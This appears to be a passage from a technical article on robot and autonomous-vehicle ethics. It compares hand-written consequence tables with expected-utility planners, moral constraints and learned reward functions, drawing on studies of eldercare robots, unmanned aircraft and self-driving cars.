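With equal weights, a collision value of 4 is only one point below the threshold, so the designer needs to be fairly sure of it. With a weight of 10, any whole number from 0 to 9 leads to the same action, so the designer doesn't need to decide whether a bump is a 4 or a 6.

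If several values are uncertain, the designer can enter a range for each. Krisper recommends this for risk assessment in general, using a computer to draw values from the ranges many times. Suppose the collision could score anywhere from 2 to 6 for the robot and, independently, the same for the human, with every value equally likely. The robot then intervenes in 87.5% of draws under a sum with equal weights, and in all of them under the precedence rule. For a robot with four scores and 30 candidate actions, simulation is more practical than working out the thresholds by hand.

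### Finding the point of indifference

Sensitivity analysis identifies the values that matter but can't show whether they are right. To check that, the designer has to compare the values with people's judgements about outcomes. Knox and colleagues did this for reward functions, the formulas that score a self-driving car's behaviour while its software learns by trial and error. A reward function resembles a table's weighted sum, except that higher scores are better and the score covers a whole drive.

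"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car. The paper calculates both cars' scores under the nine published reward functions for which this was possible, and seven of the nine gave the crash a better score.

They then tested how much risk each function would accept. Driving is a gamble between a successful trip and a crash, and staying parked is the safe alternative. Let p be the probability of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

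score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −900. Then p is 0.9, so driving scores as well as staying parked even if one trip in ten ends in a crash. If each trip is 10 km long and the crash happens halfway, that is one collision every 95 km. To require a million kilometres per collision, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million. Few people would reach that number by rating how bad a crash feels.

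Knox and colleagues compared the results with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable.

The researchers roughly estimated the figure for drunk teenagers by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the age group's crash rate. The gap is 2,000-fold, so the imprecision doesn't matter much. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it. The functions came from research papers, so the results don't show how any commercial self-driving car behaves.

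Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the weights or the list of factors by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. This method probably explains much of the error in the weights, because a car can learn to drive well in the test situations even if the formula penalizes crashes far too lightly. The error may then show up only in a situation nobody tested.

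One argument for keeping the crash penalty low during training is that the software crashes often while it is learning, so a realistic penalty may teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a low penalty and raise it as the driving improves. This argument doesn't apply to a hand-written table, because the robot doesn't learn from it and the values can be realistic from the start.

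The same test works on the human column of the 2014 table, where safe is 0, a bump is 4 and a fall is 10. A certain bump is as bad as a 40% chance of a fall, since 4 is 40% of 10. Taken literally, the values imply that the robot should bump into a person to prevent a fall only if she is more than 40% likely to fall. Most passers-by would surely risk a bump at much lower odds. The 2014 rule never used the values this way, because it treated each forecast as certain.

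A designer who would accept a bump to prevent a 1% chance of a fatal fall has to score the fall as 100 times as bad as the bump, for example 400 and 4. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 can't represent this, because even with the fall at 10 and the bump at 1, the chance of a fall must be at least 10% to justify the bump.

Nurses, engineers and patients may well give different percentages, and Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a scoring formula matches the interests of everyone it affects. Still, a question about odds is more concrete than whether a bump is a 4 or a 6. One person's answers can also conflict. Someone who chooses 1% has implied that 101 bumps are worse than a death. If they also insist that no number of bumps could justify a death, no set of values can fit both answers as long as the software adds up harm across people.

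## What does the robot do in situations the designer did not foresee?

Accurate values don't help if the table lacks the action, person or hazard that matters. The robot usually has no sign that anything is missing. Its selection rule picks the best action in the table, and the robot carries it out exactly as it would in a situation the designer had foreseen.

### Four kinds of gap

A table can lack the right action, omit a hazard, leave out someone affected, or rate an outcome for the wrong context.

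Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, give an example of a missing action. An unmanned naval ship is guarding a shipping lane when pirates attack a merchant vessel. At the same moment, the ship spots an unidentified object adrift. It is supposed to inspect such objects, but if it stops to do so, it will reach the pirates too late. If it leaves, it may never find the object again. A table with only these two actions forces the ship to neglect one duty, whatever values the designer assigns. But the ship also has a small aerial drone, which it normally uses to track lifeboats. The drone could mark the object with a beacon while the ship deals with the pirates.

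Suppose the robot's world model in the hole scenario doesn't include the hole. The simulator then predicts a collision if the robot goes ahead right, and no harm from the other three actions, provided that the robot and the person don't meet further on. The human column is 0, 0, 4, 0. Under the 2014 rule, the software excludes ahead right, the only action that would have saved her. The controller chooses among the other three, and will drive the robot into the hole if the robot's goal lies beyond it.

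*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The software ranks the things to avoid from 1 (least serious) to 4 (most serious).

| Route | Listed risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
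| Turn left | Damaging itself, hitting the runway lights | 1 and 2 |
| Turn right | Damaging itself, hitting the worker | 1 and 3 |
| Straight on | Hitting the manned aircraft | 4 |

The software compares the most serious risk of each route, so the aircraft turns left. If the designer had left people off the list because nobody should be on foot there, the only listed risk of turning right would be damage to the aircraft. Turning right would then rank as the best of the three routes, and the aircraft would head for the worker.

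Context can also change how bad an outcome is. Dennis and colleagues point out that moving ten metres to the left may endanger people if the aircraft is on the ground but is harmless in the air. Jones and colleagues describe a subtler case in which a sailor falls overboard from a ship with urgent orders to return to port. The ship turns back to search, but it has limited fuel. Over 1,000 simulated voyages, the researchers tried policies that weighed the rescue against the risk of not getting home. Under some policies, the ship left after spotting the sailor. Most people would find this much worse than ending an unsuccessful search, but the sailor is lost in both cases, so a table with a single value for "sailor lost" could not distinguish them. A policy of never leaving a sailor once the ship had spotted one performed almost as well overall.

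### How fast a complete table grows

A designer who tried to close these gaps by covering every situation in advance would have to fill in 43,008 cells for the eldercare robot. The robot has only ten yes-or-no perceptions, but these allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Each combination needs 42 values, one for each of the six actions under each of the seven duties.

Some combinations can't occur. The battery can't be both low and full, and a patient can't ignore a warning that the robot hasn't given. Presumably a patient also can't be engaged and have no interaction at the same time. Each exclusion removes a quarter of the remaining combinations, leaving 432 situations and 18,144 cells. But one more yes-or-no perception, such as whether a visitor is in the room, would double both numbers.

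Positions add situations even faster. In 2015, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used a board of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the middle, which leaves 24 places to stand, far fewer than in a real room. One robot and one person can stand on it in 552 different arrangements. A second person raises this to 12,144 if the table distinguishes between the two people.

Anderson and Anderson argue that when there are many actions, listing the preferable one in every case is likely to be "difficult or impossible". They recommend rules instead, because the preference depends on a smaller number of ethically relevant features. The eldercare robot's six actions form 15 pairs, so a complete list would need up to 15,360 comparisons. According to Dennis and Fisher, the principle in the 2016 version of that robot divides all possible comparisons into 13 regions.

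The rules shorten the list of verdicts, but the software still needs the right duty values. If it gives a reminder a 0 for autonomy when the reminder humiliates the patient, the principle will rank the actions using a wrong value. Anderson and Anderson also describe the answers for untested cases as provisional, but the robot acts on them in the same way as on answers an ethicist has approved.

### Stored answers and simulation

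Vanderelst and Winfield classify methods of predicting outcomes by whether the robot retrieves a stored association between an action and its outcome or simulates the action when it needs to. They also classify them by fidelity, meaning how closely the prediction reproduces the details of the world.

| | Low fidelity | High fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A lookup table with the consequences of delivering a package to each room | A neural network that predicts how an action will change the robot's sensor readings |
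| Simulation | Straight-line paths for the robot and the person, as in the Nao trials | A physics simulator that also models the sensors |

Looking up a consequence in a table usually takes less computing than simulating it, but it works only for situations that somebody has stored. If a hole is half a metre further to the left, a table organised by position needs a new entry, while a simulator needs only the new coordinates. The simulator can therefore make a correct prediction for an arrangement that nobody has seen.

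A robot can model only what its sensors detect and its world model can represent. Vanderelst and Winfield are therefore too optimistic when they claim that simulation avoids the need for an exhaustive analysis of hazards because the robot models the hazards itself in real time. As Winfield describes it, the world model contains the terrain, obstacles such as walls, hazards such as holes, and moving objects, including people. Such a simulator might treat a live electric cable on the floor as a small obstacle or ignore it. It would then predict that a person could step on the cable safely.

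A detailed physics simulator can detect some hazards that nobody has labelled. In Winfield's chapter, the simulator registers a fall into the hole as a collision with the bottom. The same calculation should work for a ditch or a stairwell if the robot has an accurate map of the ground. But detailed simulation can be slow. Winfield cites a simulation of a complex humanoid that ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation, so looking 10 seconds ahead would take about 40 seconds for each action.

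Simulating movement also doesn't help with some of the eldercare robot's duties. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation can't establish whether an action threatens someone's autonomy. They think simulating the flow of information might be enough to find privacy risks on social media, but probably not among a family and its health workers. For the medication example, Vanderelst and Winfield themselves suggest getting the predicted benefits and harms from a health worker or a database. That would be a lookup rather than a simulation, so a robot with several duties would probably need both.

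### Stopping, asking and handing over

When a robot has no good option, stopping often works if the robot is itself the main danger, as with an industrial arm. Standing still is one of the two safe actions in Winfield's example of a robot alone between a wall and a hole, but in the 2014 table it is one of the worst actions for the person, because the robot could have helped them. Stopping also isn't always possible, as with the aircraft that has lost its brakes.

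The robot could look for another action. Vanderelst and Winfield proposed a feedback loop that would do this. If the software predicts that opening the door to room 221 will hit someone, it sends that prediction back to the module that generates actions, and the module might add "warn the person, then open the door". They did not include the loop in their Nao trials, but Bremner and colleagues later built a robot that added interception points when its usual tasks were all unsafe. A loop of this kind can add a missing action only if the robot predicts the harm, so it would not start a search if the person behind the door were missing from the robot's model.

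Asking people works best when the robot is unsure what they want. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home-support robot might check that a smoker knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke. A designer could not settle this in advance by giving autonomy a single value, because the right choice depends on what that person knows and wants. But asking takes too long when someone is about to reach a hole, and the person can't warn the robot about a hazard that neither has noticed.

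Handing the decision to a human overseer has its own drawbacks. In the eldercare example from Anderson and colleagues, notifying the overseer has the worst score for autonomy, −2, because it reports on the patient to someone else. A designer who made this the automatic response to every unfamiliar situation would be giving the patient's privacy less weight than the robot's uncertainty. The overseer must also be available and understand the situation quickly enough to act.

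### Falling back on ranked principles

Dennis and colleagues built a programming language called Ethan so that an aircraft could choose for itself what to do when its normal procedures were not enough. In normal operation, the aircraft follows stored plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, and the researchers assume that these plans are ethical. If no plan applies, or the aircraft has tried one and it hasn't worked, the software gets alternatives from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it might violate.

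The software then compares each plan's most serious violation. If two plans tie, it counts the violations at that level before moving on to less serious ones. For example, an aircraft that is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site has three options.

| Landing site | Ranks of the principles at risk (5 is worst) |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 |
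| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

The field with people is the worst choice because it is the only option with a 5. The other two tie at 4, so the software compares them at the next level down and chooses the road, which has no 3. In another scenario, an intruder approaches head-on and the aircraft turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder is still on a collision course. The aircraft then breaks the rule and turns left. When that fails too, it returns to base.

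These scenarios show that a ranking can produce sensible choices from a list of labelled plans, but not that the aircraft can cope with something its designers hadn't foreseen. The emergencies were outside the aircraft's normal plans, but the researchers had anticipated all of them and wrote a planner for each scenario with the routes and risks already in it. They also assumed that the designer knows every context and that the aircraft is in only one context at a time.

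The general principles needed adjusting even in these familiar contexts. In the paper's general ranking, damage to property is less serious than damage to the aircraft, but on the runway, hitting the airport's lights is worse than damaging the aircraft. If one route risked only the lights and another only the aircraft, the two rankings would lead to opposite choices. An aircraft in an unfamiliar place would have only the general ranking, with nobody to correct the order.

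The direction of the numbers is also easy to get wrong. The printed program for the runway scenario assigns 1 to the manned aircraft and 4 to the robot aircraft's own safety, the reverse of the ranks in the text. Because the paper defines higher numbers as worse, these values would make the robot fly straight into the manned aircraft. The listing is probably a misprint, since the paper reports that the robot turned left.

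For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues only propose a solution. When the aircraft entered one, it would send its general principles to a "context agent", a program that would reply with the specific outcomes that violate them there. An airfield's agent might reply that crossing a certain line endangers people. This could work for an airfield that is new to the aircraft but familiar to the people who run it. It would not help in a situation that nobody had foreseen, because no one would have written an agent for it.

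### Conflicts that a ranking cannot settle

Ranking duties doesn't help when a single duty requires incompatible actions. In another simulation by Jones and colleagues, pirates attack four merchant vessels at once and the naval ship can reach only one in time. Its orders to stop pirate attacks apply equally to all four. The e-puck had the same problem with two proxy humans.

Jones and colleagues compared three ways for the ship to choose between attacks: the nearest attack, the vessel with the highest likely ransom, or the greatest expected saving in ransom, given the chance of arriving before the pirates board. The third method did best over 1,000 runs. This isn't surprising, because they measured success by the ransom avoided, which that method is designed to maximise. But the comparison does show that the ship can use information about distance and timing to choose when its orders don't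 specify what to do.

In a later version of the scenario, the ship receives a memo from its command reporting that merchant vessels of all sizes are getting water cannons, which work reasonably well against pirates. If the software doesn't account for the memo, the ship sometimes protects vessels that could have defended themselves and leaves others exposed. The results improve when it does. The original predictions were right when written, so a table can develop gaps after its designer has finished it. The robot also needs some way to judge new information, since a memo from command deserves more trust than a random post on social media.

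Jones and colleagues use these scenarios to list the knowledge an autonomous system needs to resolve a new conflict, including which actions might be useful outside their normal setting, how reliable its information is, and what kind of conflict it is facing. They outline a procedure in which the system recognises that the conflict is new, classifies it, looks for relevant information, chooses a course of action, and checks whether it worked. None of the ten earlier approaches they reviewed met all the requirements.

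The researchers did not build a general system that follows the procedure. In the simulations, they supplied the information that turned out to be relevant, such as the memo and the ransom values. The drone example has no experimental results. They also relied on their own view of what most people would expect the ship to do, rather than asking people. The simulations are good evidence that missing information can lead to bad choices, but not that a machine can work out for itself what is missing.

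Recognising that a conflict is new may be the hardest step, because the robot has to do it before it acts. The 2014 consequence engine does not include this step.

### Is a narrow domain enough?

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that because a robot has limited movements and sensors and a particular job, designers should be able to write a limited set of rules that guarantees ethical behaviour within that job, without solving ethics in general. They think a good driver may be easier to define than a good person.

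They make a similar argument about predicting people. The robot's model of a person needs to be only as complex as the robot and its job require. Their 2017 article gives the examples of a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her, neither of which needs to understand people in general.

The argument has some merit. A team of nurses could review the eldercare robot's chosen action in each of its 432 plausible situations. At five minutes each, this would take 36 hours, a modest amount of work given that the robot will look after vulnerable people. But such a review would soon become impossible as a robot's range of tasks grew.

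But the review would be complete only for what the robot can perceive, so a table with a value in every cell could still have poor coverage. The robot's software registers that a patient has been still for too long but does not distinguish a patient who has collapsed from one who is asleep, so both produce the same combination of perceptions and get the same response. The ten perceptions also do not include smoke or an open window in winter.

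Vanderelst and Winfield's own experiment is also evidence against them. Few domains are narrower than the Nao's arena, yet they did not foresee that the robot would save the proxy human who was further from danger. Their rules were complete in that they gave every predicted outcome a value, but those values led the robot to a choice they didn't want. The preprint suggests formally checking the software for unwanted behaviour, but somebody would still have to specify what counts as unwanted.

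The argument has not had a proper field test. Winfield said in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use, so there is no record of how often one meets a case its designer left out. Accidents with ordinary service robots could reveal which hazards designers tend to overlook, but those robots don't choose actions from a table of this kind. A useful trial would record every time staff had to step in, and whether the cause was an action, hazard or person missing from the table, or a value that was wrong for the context.

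A value could turn out wrong even in a job as narrow as getting past people in a corridor. If the care robot in Landuyt's study moved from the hospital to the care home, its actions, the hazards and the kinds of people it met could all stay the same, but its values would no longer match what people there wanted.

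## How does a table compare with planning by expected utility?

Even a table with the right rows and sensible values can treat a possible fall like a certain one. Expected utility takes that difference into account. It is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is one of its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the robot takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's value. The 2014 scale measures danger, so a robot using it would choose the action with the lowest average danger.

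### A fall that may not happen

Suppose the person falls with probability p if the robot stands still, and a collision is certain if the robot intervenes. Her expected danger is 10p in the first case and 4 in the second. If only her danger counts, the robot should intervene when p exceeds 0.4. If the robot's own danger counts equally, the total danger of intervening is 8, so p must exceed 0.8. With a weight of w on her danger, the threshold for p is 0.4 + 0.4/w.

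| Weight on the human (w) | The robot intervenes if the chance of a fall is above |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 100% (never) |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 10 | 44% |
| Only the human counts | 40% |

A table hides this threshold if the software enters only the most likely outcome in each cell. Standing still then gets a 10 in the human column if p is above 0.5, and a 0 if it is below. Under the 2014 rule, the robot intervenes only when p is above 0.5, whether the designer rated the bump 1, 4 or 9. A designer who would accept a bump to prevent a 1% chance of a fatal fall would get a robot that stands still when the chance is 49%, and no change to the values would fix this. The Bristol engine made a single straight-line forecast and didn't estimate p.

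The collision is uncertain too. Let c be the chance that the robot bumps into her if it steps in, and q the chance that stepping in prevents a fall that would otherwise happen. If the harms of a bump and a fall add up, and only harm to her counts, the robot should step in when p × q is greater than 0.4c. In the laboratory the proxies turned away without contact, so c was close to 0 and even a small chance of a fall justified stepping in. With a real person, c might be 25% and q 50%, so the robot should step in if a fall is more than 20% likely.

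A designer can't simply multiply the 2014 values by probabilities, though. They already combine likelihood with severity, so likelihood would count twice.

Probabilities also make a precedence rule harder to use, because expected values rarely tie. With values of only 0, 4 and 10, several actions often tie for the human, and the robot then uses its own column to choose between them. If one action instead leaves a person with a 1% chance of falling and another with a 0.9% chance, their expected values are 0.10 and 0.09. The filter keeps only the second action, even if that action destroys the robot. The designer would need to set a margin within which two values count as equal, or a level of danger that counts as safe enough.

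### Looking more than one move ahead

Averaging over outcomes doesn't tell the robot what it will be able to do afterwards. The usual model for that is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such move. Its solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give the standard equation for the value of a state under the best policy:

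V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and R is the immediate reward. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the score of an action includes the value of the state it leads to.

This matters when a harmless move leads into a trap. On the 2014 scale, where low numbers are good, a robot might have these two moves:

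| First move | Danger now | Least danger available next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the near side of the hole | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Squeeze past the person | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A robot that judges one move at a time stays where it is, and then all its options have a danger score of 10. A planner looks ahead and accepts a score of 2 now to avoid the 10. It would stay only if it discounted the next step's danger by more than 80%.

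Dennis and colleagues admit that their engine can't detect such a trap, because it simulates only one action at a time. Something similar happened on their 5 by 5 board. At the start, neither of the two people was close enough to the hole to count as in danger, so the robot went to the safe square nearest its goal, in the far corner. From there, the hole could lie between the robot and the second person. The first person never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to how they set up the simulation. A planner given each person's 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at every turn could have counted that risk before choosing the corner.

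Planning ahead can also favour waiting. Suppose the chance of a fall is 30%, and the robot can watch for another second to see whether the person is stopping and still reach her in time. Counting only harm to her, the expected harm is 4 if the robot collides with her now and 3 if it does nothing. If it waits and intervenes only if she keeps walking, the expected harm is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2. The Bristol robots got some of this benefit without planning for it, since they made a new forecast every half second. But they could not predict when a delay would put her out of reach.

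Svegliato and colleagues call robots of the Bristol type "myopic". *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses the same word for systems that treat each decision independently. The description is slightly too harsh for the e-puck, which looked 10 seconds ahead, but only for a single action, not a sequence.

Longer plans take more computing. With 30 candidate actions, there are 900 sequences of two. If each sequence covers 10 simulated seconds, the e-puck's simulator would need 15 seconds to try them all, and the person would be in the hole by then. Methods for solving MDPs avoid much of this work by calculating a value for each state and reusing it, but they need a manageable number of states.

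*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that can combine several moral theories and rank them. In the test case, Hal needs insulin and could steal it from Carla. The planner chose theft when Hal's and Carla's interests had equal rank, and still chose it after the researchers added a law against stealing. The problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, about half the number of ways to place one robot and one person on the 5 by 5 board, but in one configuration the planner had to examine 271 of them. Adding moral considerations generally made the planner slower.

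### A car that estimates injuries

Automated driving is a much more detailed version of the hole problem, because a car constantly shifts small risks between its passengers and other people. If it moves left to give a cyclist more room, it gets closer to a lorry. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that takes these risks into account.

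The planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for every road user on each path. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go, giving probabilities around the most likely route. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation covers only injuries to people, so the car's own column represents its passengers, unlike the robot's column in the 2014 table.

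The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, who collide at an angle α, the change for A is:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 47.6 km/h and the car's by 2.4 km/h. One collision therefore gets two very different values, whereas the 2014 table gives both parties a 4. A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

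H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve as the Nao's safety formula, but Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability of a serious injury or worse, so a life-changing injury and a death count the same in the model.

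The model also leaves out age and sex, in line with ethics guidelines that forbid cars from discriminating between people. Leaving them out is defensible for a car, but less so for a care robot that works among frail patients.

The planner then applies a maximum acceptable risk. If any paths stay below this limit, the car must take one of them, and the planner chooses among them by adding up penalties for risk, slow progress and discomfort. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind. When every path exceeds the limit, the planner chooses by risk alone.

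The risk term is itself a weighted sum. It includes the average risk to everyone, the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A fourth part gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. The researchers left it out of their tests because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

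### Where the car's weights came from

The first version gave the principles equal weights as a placeholder, and Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that the real weights should come from a social consensus. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) reports a later online survey in which 247 people answered nine questions. Geisslinger used their answers to calculate average weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm. Most participants were men in their twenties, and most were German.

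These weights can be tried out on two of the dissertation's own examples, each a choice between two options for two people.

| Option | Average risk | Difference | Worst harm | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.37** |
| Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.6 | **0.51** |
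| Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.62 |

In the first pair, the planner spreads the risk, as many people would. In the second, it chooses certain injuries for both people. Geisslinger uses that example to show how a planner goes wrong if it considers only the worst harm, and he combines the principles to avoid such results. With the survey's weights, the combined planner makes the same choice. (The totals leave out an exponent that the planner applies to the worst harm, but at the values it allows, the exponent would only widen both gaps.)

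Participants also varied widely around the average, and the weights their answers implied for the worst harm were spread over about 85 percentage points. Still, some set of weights fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the three principles seem to capture how most participants thought.

The survey asked how to divide risk between people, but not how much risk to accept for a faster journey. Geisslinger set the weight between risk and speed himself, by experiment. That weight matters at least as much as how the risk is divided, because it determines the total risk.

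### What the vehicle simulations found

Geisslinger compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and with a baseline that ignored risk. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, the baseline caused the most harm to every group. The ethical planner caused 0.51 more harm than the selfish one to its own car's occupants and 0.84 less to everyone else.

The net gain is therefore 0.33, on a total of 15.21 for the ethical planner. Since H is a probability of serious injury, this is about a third of a serious injury in 2,000 scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous. The planner did shift risk away from people outside the car, but a difference this small could easily be due to a few accidents. Minimising average risk alone gave a lower total, 14.90, so the concern for fairness slightly reduced overall safety. TUM (2023), the team's university, announced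 that it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car may have enough information to overtake safely through another driver's blind spot, but the other driver can't predict the manoeuvre. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain others are about what the car will do. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they couldn't. At the hole, too, a person who doesn't see the robot coming is more likely to trip over it.

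In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that balanced risk to its own car against risk to other road users accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for its own car than one that considered only its own car. It reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A third planner considered only the other road users and did worst overall. It put its own car at significant risk without making the others consistently much safer than the balanced planner did.

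That is a mild warning about rules that use only the human column, although a wrecked e-puck matters far less than an injured passenger. The evidence is limited because the other vehicles didn't react to the car and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels.

### Moral rules as limits

Svegliato and colleagues avoid turning morality into a cost. They argue that a small change to the formula a planner maximises can change its behaviour a great deal, and that a single formula has to convert between things with no common measure, such as minutes and duties. Their planner maximises the value of its task, but only among the policies that pass a moral test:

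maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

Here π is a policy and ρ is a moral principle that the policy either satisfies or violates. This resembles the 2014 robot's division between engine and controller, except that the test covers everything the robot will do, not just its next action.

Three kinds of test were tried on a simulated car whose task was to cross a town quickly. The "price of morality" measures how much worse the car did at this task under the tests.

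| Moral test | Setting | Price on three journeys |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of reaching a forbidden state | No speeding | 15–20% |
| | Also no normal speed among many pedestrians | 21–28% |
| Penalties for neglected duties stay within a tolerance | Tolerance of 3 | 16–24% |
| | Tolerance of 9 | 7–19% |
| Only actions that a good driver has demonstrated | Cautious driving | 21–28% |
| | Also avoiding highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

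Designers can use these figures to see what they give up by imposing each rule, which they can't do with the 2014 table. A limit can also express the ban on causing injury, which the table's numbers could not. The designer forbids any state in which the robot has hit someone but permits the state in which the person has fallen by herself, so the robot stays out of her way.

However, an absolute ban works badly when outcomes are uncertain, because it excludes every action with even a tiny chance of reaching the forbidden state. Near people, that may be every action. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a car that accepts no risk of collision can't drive at all. If the designer forbids both the collision and the fall, and the fall is certain without the collision, no policy is allowed. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider it, but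 that doesn't help a robot already at the hole. The limit in Geisslinger's planner is more practical, because the car takes the least risky path when no path meets the limit.

A tolerance avoids this problem, but the planner can end up using it in ordinary driving. With the tolerance at 9, the simulated car sometimes sped on the first road in light pedestrian traffic, and drove there at normal speed in heavy traffic, because the resulting penalties stayed within the tolerance. A designer who meant the tolerance for emergencies would not want this behavior.

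Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to make the car follow a set of rules in two ways, by adjusting its rewards and by writing a limit. Every limit worked, and writing one took 24 minutes on average. Adjusting the rewards took 45 minutes, and most of the results broke the rules or wasted time. The sample was small, and one of the rules allowed a certain kind of fast driving "at most once in expectation", which a limit can express almost directly. Still, the result fits what Knox and colleagues found about reward functions that designers tune by trial and error.

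### What a designer still has to write

Planning by expected utility handles uncertain forecasts and moves that close off later options better than the 2014 table does, but the designer still has to make moral choices. Designers can use crash data to estimate the chance of a serious injury at 30 km/h, but they have to choose the weight on equality, the maximum acceptable risk or the penalty for a neglected duty themselves. Checking whether these numbers are well calibrated is as hard as checking the table's 4 and 10, and there are more of them to check.

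A planner can have the same gaps as a table. Svegliato and colleagues give the example of a car whose moral rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife, and suggest explaining this to the owner in the manual. The planner would find the best policy as if wildlife did not exist.

The planners' choices are also much harder to understand. A nurse can check a table's four rows in a minute, while the 2,000 driving scenarios required about a million planned paths. If the car passes too close to a cyclist, the cause could be the predicted route, the harm curve, any of the weights or the limit. This comparison somewhat overstates the table's advantage, because the working e-puck used a formula instead of four rows, and few nurses could have checked it.

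For a robot with one simple job, a designer could get much of the benefit by working out the threshold in advance and adding it to the table as a condition. "Step in if the chance of a fall is above 10%" is as easy to read as a 4, and people can argue about it. The robot would need a reliable estimate of that chance, which the Bristol robots never produced.

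## How does a table compare with values learned from data?

A designer sets the numbers in a consequence table by hand, as well as the weights and limits in a planner that uses expected utility. Software can instead infer values from people's behaviour, or use a large AI model to judge whether an action looks dangerous. Both of these alternatives give answers for situations the designer never listed, but nobody can read those answers in advance the way they can read the entries in a table.

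| Part | Hand-written table | Reward learning | AI model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions | Designer or planner | Designer or planner | Usually another program |
| Prediction | Simulator | Simulator | The judging model |
| Outcome values | Designer | Inferred from people's choices | The judging model |
| Selection rule | Designer | Best total score | Allow, block or rank |

Some robots go further and have no list of actions at all, because a trained model turns camera images and instructions directly into movements.

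### Inferring values from what people do

Suppose an operator steers the robot by remote control in the hole scenario. The software records her choices and describes each option by its danger to the robot and to the person. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to search for weights that make the options she chose score better than the ones she didn't choose.

If the demonstrator drives the robot ahead and to the right, the robot and the person each get a danger score of 4, whereas standing still would have given the robot a 0 and the person a 10. A weighted sum agrees with her choice only if the person's danger has a weight above 2/3 relative to the robot's. If she later declines to wreck the robot to reduce someone's danger from 4 to 3, the weight must also be below 10. Every weight between 2/3 and 10 fits both demonstrations, so the software needs more demonstrations to narrow the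 range. It could also estimate the scores of 4 and 10 from demonstrations, but that would take more data.

People also make mistakes, so the software shouldn't treat every choice as the best one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a common model in which the probability of a behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its score. Under this model, a poor choice makes some weights less likely but doesn't rule them out.

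The other common source of data is choices between pairs of behaviours. People watch or read about two behaviours, A and B, and pick the better one. A standard formula links their choices to the scores R:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

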